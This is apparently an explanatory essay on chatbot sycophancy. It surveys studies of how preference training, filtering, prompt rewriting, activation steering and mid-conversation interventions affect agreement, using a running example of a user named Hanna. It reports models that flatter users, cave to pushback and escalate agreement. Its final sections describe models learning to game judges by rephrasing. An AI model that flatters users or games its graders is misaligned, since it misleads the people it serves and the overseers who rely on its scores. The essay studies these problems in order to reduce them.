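Training on people's preference for agreeable replies probably explains only part of why models learn to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three sets of preference data and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example replies that models learn to imitate during supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training. The preference data was clearly more sycophantic in only one of three model families.

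In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers published its training data, before and after preference training. After the model answered a factual question correctly, the user objected with something like "Are you sure?", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The model switched 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterward.

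About half of the preference pairs came from two other models instead of human raters. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. This is an inexpensive way to teach quality, since the large model nearly always writes better, but the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in on the sycophancy test.

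Preference training of this kind teaches a model to move toward whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues summarized the difference in sycophancy between the two teachers as

ln(*s*<sub>C</sub> / *s*<sub>R</sub>)

where *s*<sub>C</sub> is how often the teacher that wrote the preferred replies gives in, and *s*<sub>R</sub> is the same for the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. The value is zero if they are equally sycophantic, and negative if the rejected teacher is worse. When the researchers trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers, this number accounted for about 76% of the variation in how often the new models gave in. With the original pair, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, it fell to 0.6%.

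Reading the data would not have revealed this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and none showed a model giving in to a user's false correction. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't help. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the cause must be spread thinly across the whole set.

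The practical advice is to choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic, or to have a judge pick the better reply from a large pool of models. Training on pairs chosen by a judge produced less than half the increase. The study tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on quizzes with one objection, so we don't know how far its findings explain a large chatbot's agreement with Hanna about Ruth.

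### Filters that failed

Removing bad examples from fine-tuning data has also been disappointing. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and identified several habits it had acquired, including telling users that their feelings are valid. They used various methods to find the examples most responsible for each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again.

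For most habits, removing selected training examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model said it just as often after the researchers removed 10% of the data. They could clearly reduce only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee's filtering methods did work in at least one test. When they mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice into 6,000 harmless ones, a language model identified nearly all the bad examples, and removing the ones it selected lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to zero. The filters seem to work only when a behavior comes from a distinct set of examples. Rosser and Lee suggest that many habits instead belong to a general "assistant" character that the model already knows and that almost any assistant-like training brings out. They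 used a simplified training run, so the results might differ in a full-scale one.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* likewise reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, though it analyzes negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail rather than sycophancy. If filters can't remove a phrase as recognizable as "your feelings are valid", a developer shouldn't expect to stop a chatbot from siding with Hanna by deleting conversations in which a model sided with someone.

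Detecting that a dataset carries sycophancy may be easier than finding the examples responsible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction that would make a model favor the preferred replies. If the best instruction amounts to "agree with the user", the developer has a warning before training begins. SALVE detected sycophancy in 25,000 pairs that researchers had selected to transmit it. Blank and colleagues found that selecting pairs the same way hardly worked on OLMo's data, where the sycophancy was more diffuse, so it might be harder for SALVE to detect there.

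### Training on whole conversations

If the problem develops over a conversation, it makes sense to train on whole conversations. A user simulator could play Hanna for ten or twenty messages, and a judge could score the entire exchange for endorsement, validation and rehashing. The developer would then base the model's reward on the total score, including an estimate of Hanna's state at the end.

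The simulated Hanna would need to react as real users do, because the model would learn from her reactions. If she always pushed harder, the model might learn to distrust every upset user, and if she cheered up whenever it suggested a walk, it would learn to suggest walks. The trials have only begun to show how real users react.

Consistency training would avoid part of this problem. It teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. A developer could give the model Hanna's claim that work was just an excuse, once after a neutral history and once after four agreeable replies, and train it to be equally cautious both times. The developer would not need to estimate her mood. But some histories should change the answer, such as one in which Ruth has admitted to lying, so the developer would have to choose pairs in which the history adds no evidence.

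### Rewriting assertions as questions

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its input. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements with the same content. Three models were much more sycophantic toward the statements. They were also more sycophantic when the user sounded surer. "I am convinced that" led to more sycophancy than "I believe that", which led to more than a plain assertion.

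Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because the judges scored agreement with the user, and a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The more useful experiment tested ways to reduce sycophancy in response to statements. The table shows estimated sycophancy on a scale where lower is better and zero has no special meaning.

| What the researchers did | Estimated sycophancy |
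|---|---|
| Asked the model to respond, as a control | 1.13 |
| Told it not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Told it to turn the statement into a question, then answer | 0.16 |
| Had a model write the question first and passed on only that | −0.55 |

The last method probably works best because the answering model never sees that the user holds the opinion. But if Hanna writes "Ruth just used work as an excuse and I feel stupid", the question "Did Ruth use work as an excuse?" leaves out that she feels stupid, which is the part that needs a kind reply. Her earlier messages would also still contain her theory unless the developer rewrote those too. Dubois and colleagues tested only single replies, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last for twenty.

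Switching to the third person has had mixed results. Hong and colleagues had the model adopt a third-person perspective in their five-exchange debates, which reduced sycophancy by 63.8% in the best case. Dubois and colleagues instead reworded the user's statements, changing "I believe" to "the user believes". This helped only slightly, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

### Changing what the model assumes about the user

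A chatbot may agree with Hanna because it assumes she wants comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. For questions about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers.

One might hope that making a model state its assumptions would lead it to question them. Instead, this sometimes made the next reply more sycophantic. The researchers had more success by changing the assumptions inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity how strongly it represents an assumption such as "this user wants emotional support". The probe gives a direction *v* in that activity, and the researchers shifted the activity along it while the model wrote its reply:

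new activity = old activity + α*v*

Using a negative α to weaken the assumption that users wanted support or validation made two Llama models less sycophantic, and the quality of their replies, measured separately, fell by about 10% at worst. When the researchers targeted sycophancy directly, quality fell by more than 50%. The method did little to reduce factual sycophancy, and making a model assume that the user wanted objectivity made its replies vaguer. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

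These assumptions may also help explain escalation. The researchers gave three models eight very long transcripts from people who had suffered delusional spirals. In GPT-4o and Gemini, the assumptions that the user wanted support and was right grew stronger as the conversations went on. In Llama-70B they weakened, perhaps because it handles long texts badly.

Training can also shift these assumptions. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model assumed that the user was seeking validation in 27% of advice questions, but in only 10% to 17% after training on various descriptions of how people use AI. Even descriptions of antisocial users had this effect, so it is unclear what the model learned from them.

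### One safer reply at the point of escalation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about interrupting an escalating conversation. In the study, a language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each conversation had up to ten exchanges. A judge scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), and the scores rose as conversations went on.

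The researchers then went back to the first reply that scored at least 7 in a conversation and continued from there twice, once with that reply unchanged and once with a safer version in its place. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version. The difference was still there five exchanges later, with no significant sign of fading.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's own words influence what it writes later, because the two versions of the conversation were identical up to that reply. But the average improvement was only about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale. The judge also saw the preceding conversation, so the safer reply may have led it to rate the later ones more favorably. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so they may have steered the conversation back toward trouble more persistently than most people would.

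In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply, which had a much clearer effect on the chatbot's next reply than the safer chatbot message had. Companies can't decide what users write, but they can make a similar change by rewriting an assertion as a question before the model sees it.

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest checking each reply as the model writes it and softening the risky ones before the user sees them. In Hanna's conversation, the best reply to soften might be the third, where the chatbot first accepts that Ruth cares less about the friendship. If the chatbot waited until Hanna announced that she was dropping Ruth, it would have to contradict four earlier replies at once.

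### What research on co-rumination adds

Most work on sycophancy aims to make models agree less. Research on friends suggests a more specific aim. A chatbot should keep validating feelings, but stop presenting guesses about other people as facts and avoid returning to the same problem without adding anything new. It should then help the user see the situation differently or decide what to do.

Here is how the third reply to Hanna might look:

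> Being let down twice by a friend would upset most people. I can't tell from here whether work was the real reason. Do you want to ask her, or would you rather leave it for tonight?

The reply accepts her feelings and takes no position on Ruth's motives. It also gives her a way to end the conversation, whereas the original chatbot asked for another story about Ruth.

Reframing has the best support, from an experiment that measured mood on the same day. The findings against dwelling on bad feelings are mostly correlational. The evidence for moving toward action is even weaker, since friends who got stuck on a problem together felt they had made more progress.

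This research also doesn't establish how soon a chatbot should change course, so a rule such as "reframe after the third complaint" would be a guess. Whether a message adds new information is a better guide than the number of complaints. If Hanna's fifth message describes a call from Ruth, the chatbot should ask about it, but if it repeats her second message in stronger words, asking for more detail is unlikely to help.

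Reframing also doesn't suit some people, such as those who are grieving or seeking reassurance. Training a model to follow the same sequence of validation, reframing and action in every conversation would replace automatic agreement with another automatic response.

### Coldness and paternalism

Training against sycophancy can easily produce a chatbot that people wouldn't want to confide in. The accuracy prompt in FIGS had this effect on all eight models. Developers can guard against this by scoring validation separately and rejecting any change that lowers the score. They should also measure validation late in the conversation, since a chatbot that starts out warm might be curt by its tenth reply.

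A more difficult objection is that these changes are paternalistic. Hanna is an adult who may know she is venting and want to. A friend who says "You've told me this already" has earned some right to say it, and Hanna can argue back. A company that limits how long people may dwell on a problem applies one view of healthy conversation to millions of people, some from cultures where friends are expected to take sides.

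The answer depends on what the chatbot is limiting. When it declines to say that Ruth is selfish, it is declining to assert something it cannot know. This doesn't override Hanna's choices about her own life, and Ruth has an interest in it too. When the chatbot steers Hanna away from a subject for her own good, it is judging how she should spend her evening. That needs stronger evidence than anyone has now, so the chatbot should only suggest changing the subject and let Hanna decline.

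People may also want less comfort from chatbots than they get. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues showed people questions that seemed to seek reassurance. When the question was for another person, 94% thought the asker mainly wanted encouragement or comfort. When people imagined asking an AI, 58% expected that kind of answer. The two groups answered slightly different questions, since the first judged what the asker wanted and the second reported what they themselves expected. Because 58% is still a majority, the result doesn't justify withholding comfort from everyone.

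The researchers suggest showing users the model's assumptions about them and letting users correct them. Hanna could see the assumption that she wants support and change it to "an honest opinion". This respects her choice, but many people would probably still choose agreement. A compromise would be to let her choose how much the chatbot listens or advises, but not whether it makes things up about Ruth.

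### Users who leave and judges that make mistakes

A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose users to one that doesn't. The temptation to keep a chatbot agreeable is strong. Users' approval in a small test helped persuade OpenAI to release its April 2025 update. The users who most want agreement may also leave for a worse chatbot, in which case the change won't have helped them.

Their departure could also make the change look better than it was. Suppose a company finds that users of a new version are less distressed after three months. The version may have helped them, or the most distressed users may have stopped using it. To find out which, the company would have to follow up everyone assigned to the new version, including those who left.

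A user who likes a chatbot's replies won't necessarily keep using it, however. People in the British trial liked the relationship-seeking chatbots less as the month went on. A user who acts on bad advice and loses a friend may also blame the chatbot. Rules that applied to every developer would reduce the pressure to compete by making chatbots more agreeable, but they would need a reliable measure of sycophancy.

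The lack of such a measure is also a problem for training. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the judge's scores for single replies correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49. Clinicians agreed with one another even less (0.41), so the judge was no worse than a single clinician. But if a developer used the judge to select replies that scored two standard deviations above average, clinicians would rate those replies only about one standard deviation above average (0.49 × 2), assuming the scores follow bell curves. The rest of the apparent improvement would come from errors in the judge's scoring.

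Training can widen the gap, because it rewards the model for anything that raises the score, including replies the judge scores too high by mistake. If the judge penalizes statements about Ruth's motives, the model may learn to ask a question instead, such as "Do you think she does this because she doesn't value you?", and Hanna will still hear the suggestion. If the judge rewards any mention of another point of view, the model may add "Ruth may have had her reasons" to every reply and still advise Hanna to drop her.

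Developers can make this less likely by testing the finished model with a different judge and with people who played no part in training. They should read the highest-scoring conversations as well as the lowest-scoring ones, because a model that has learned to fool the judge will score very well.
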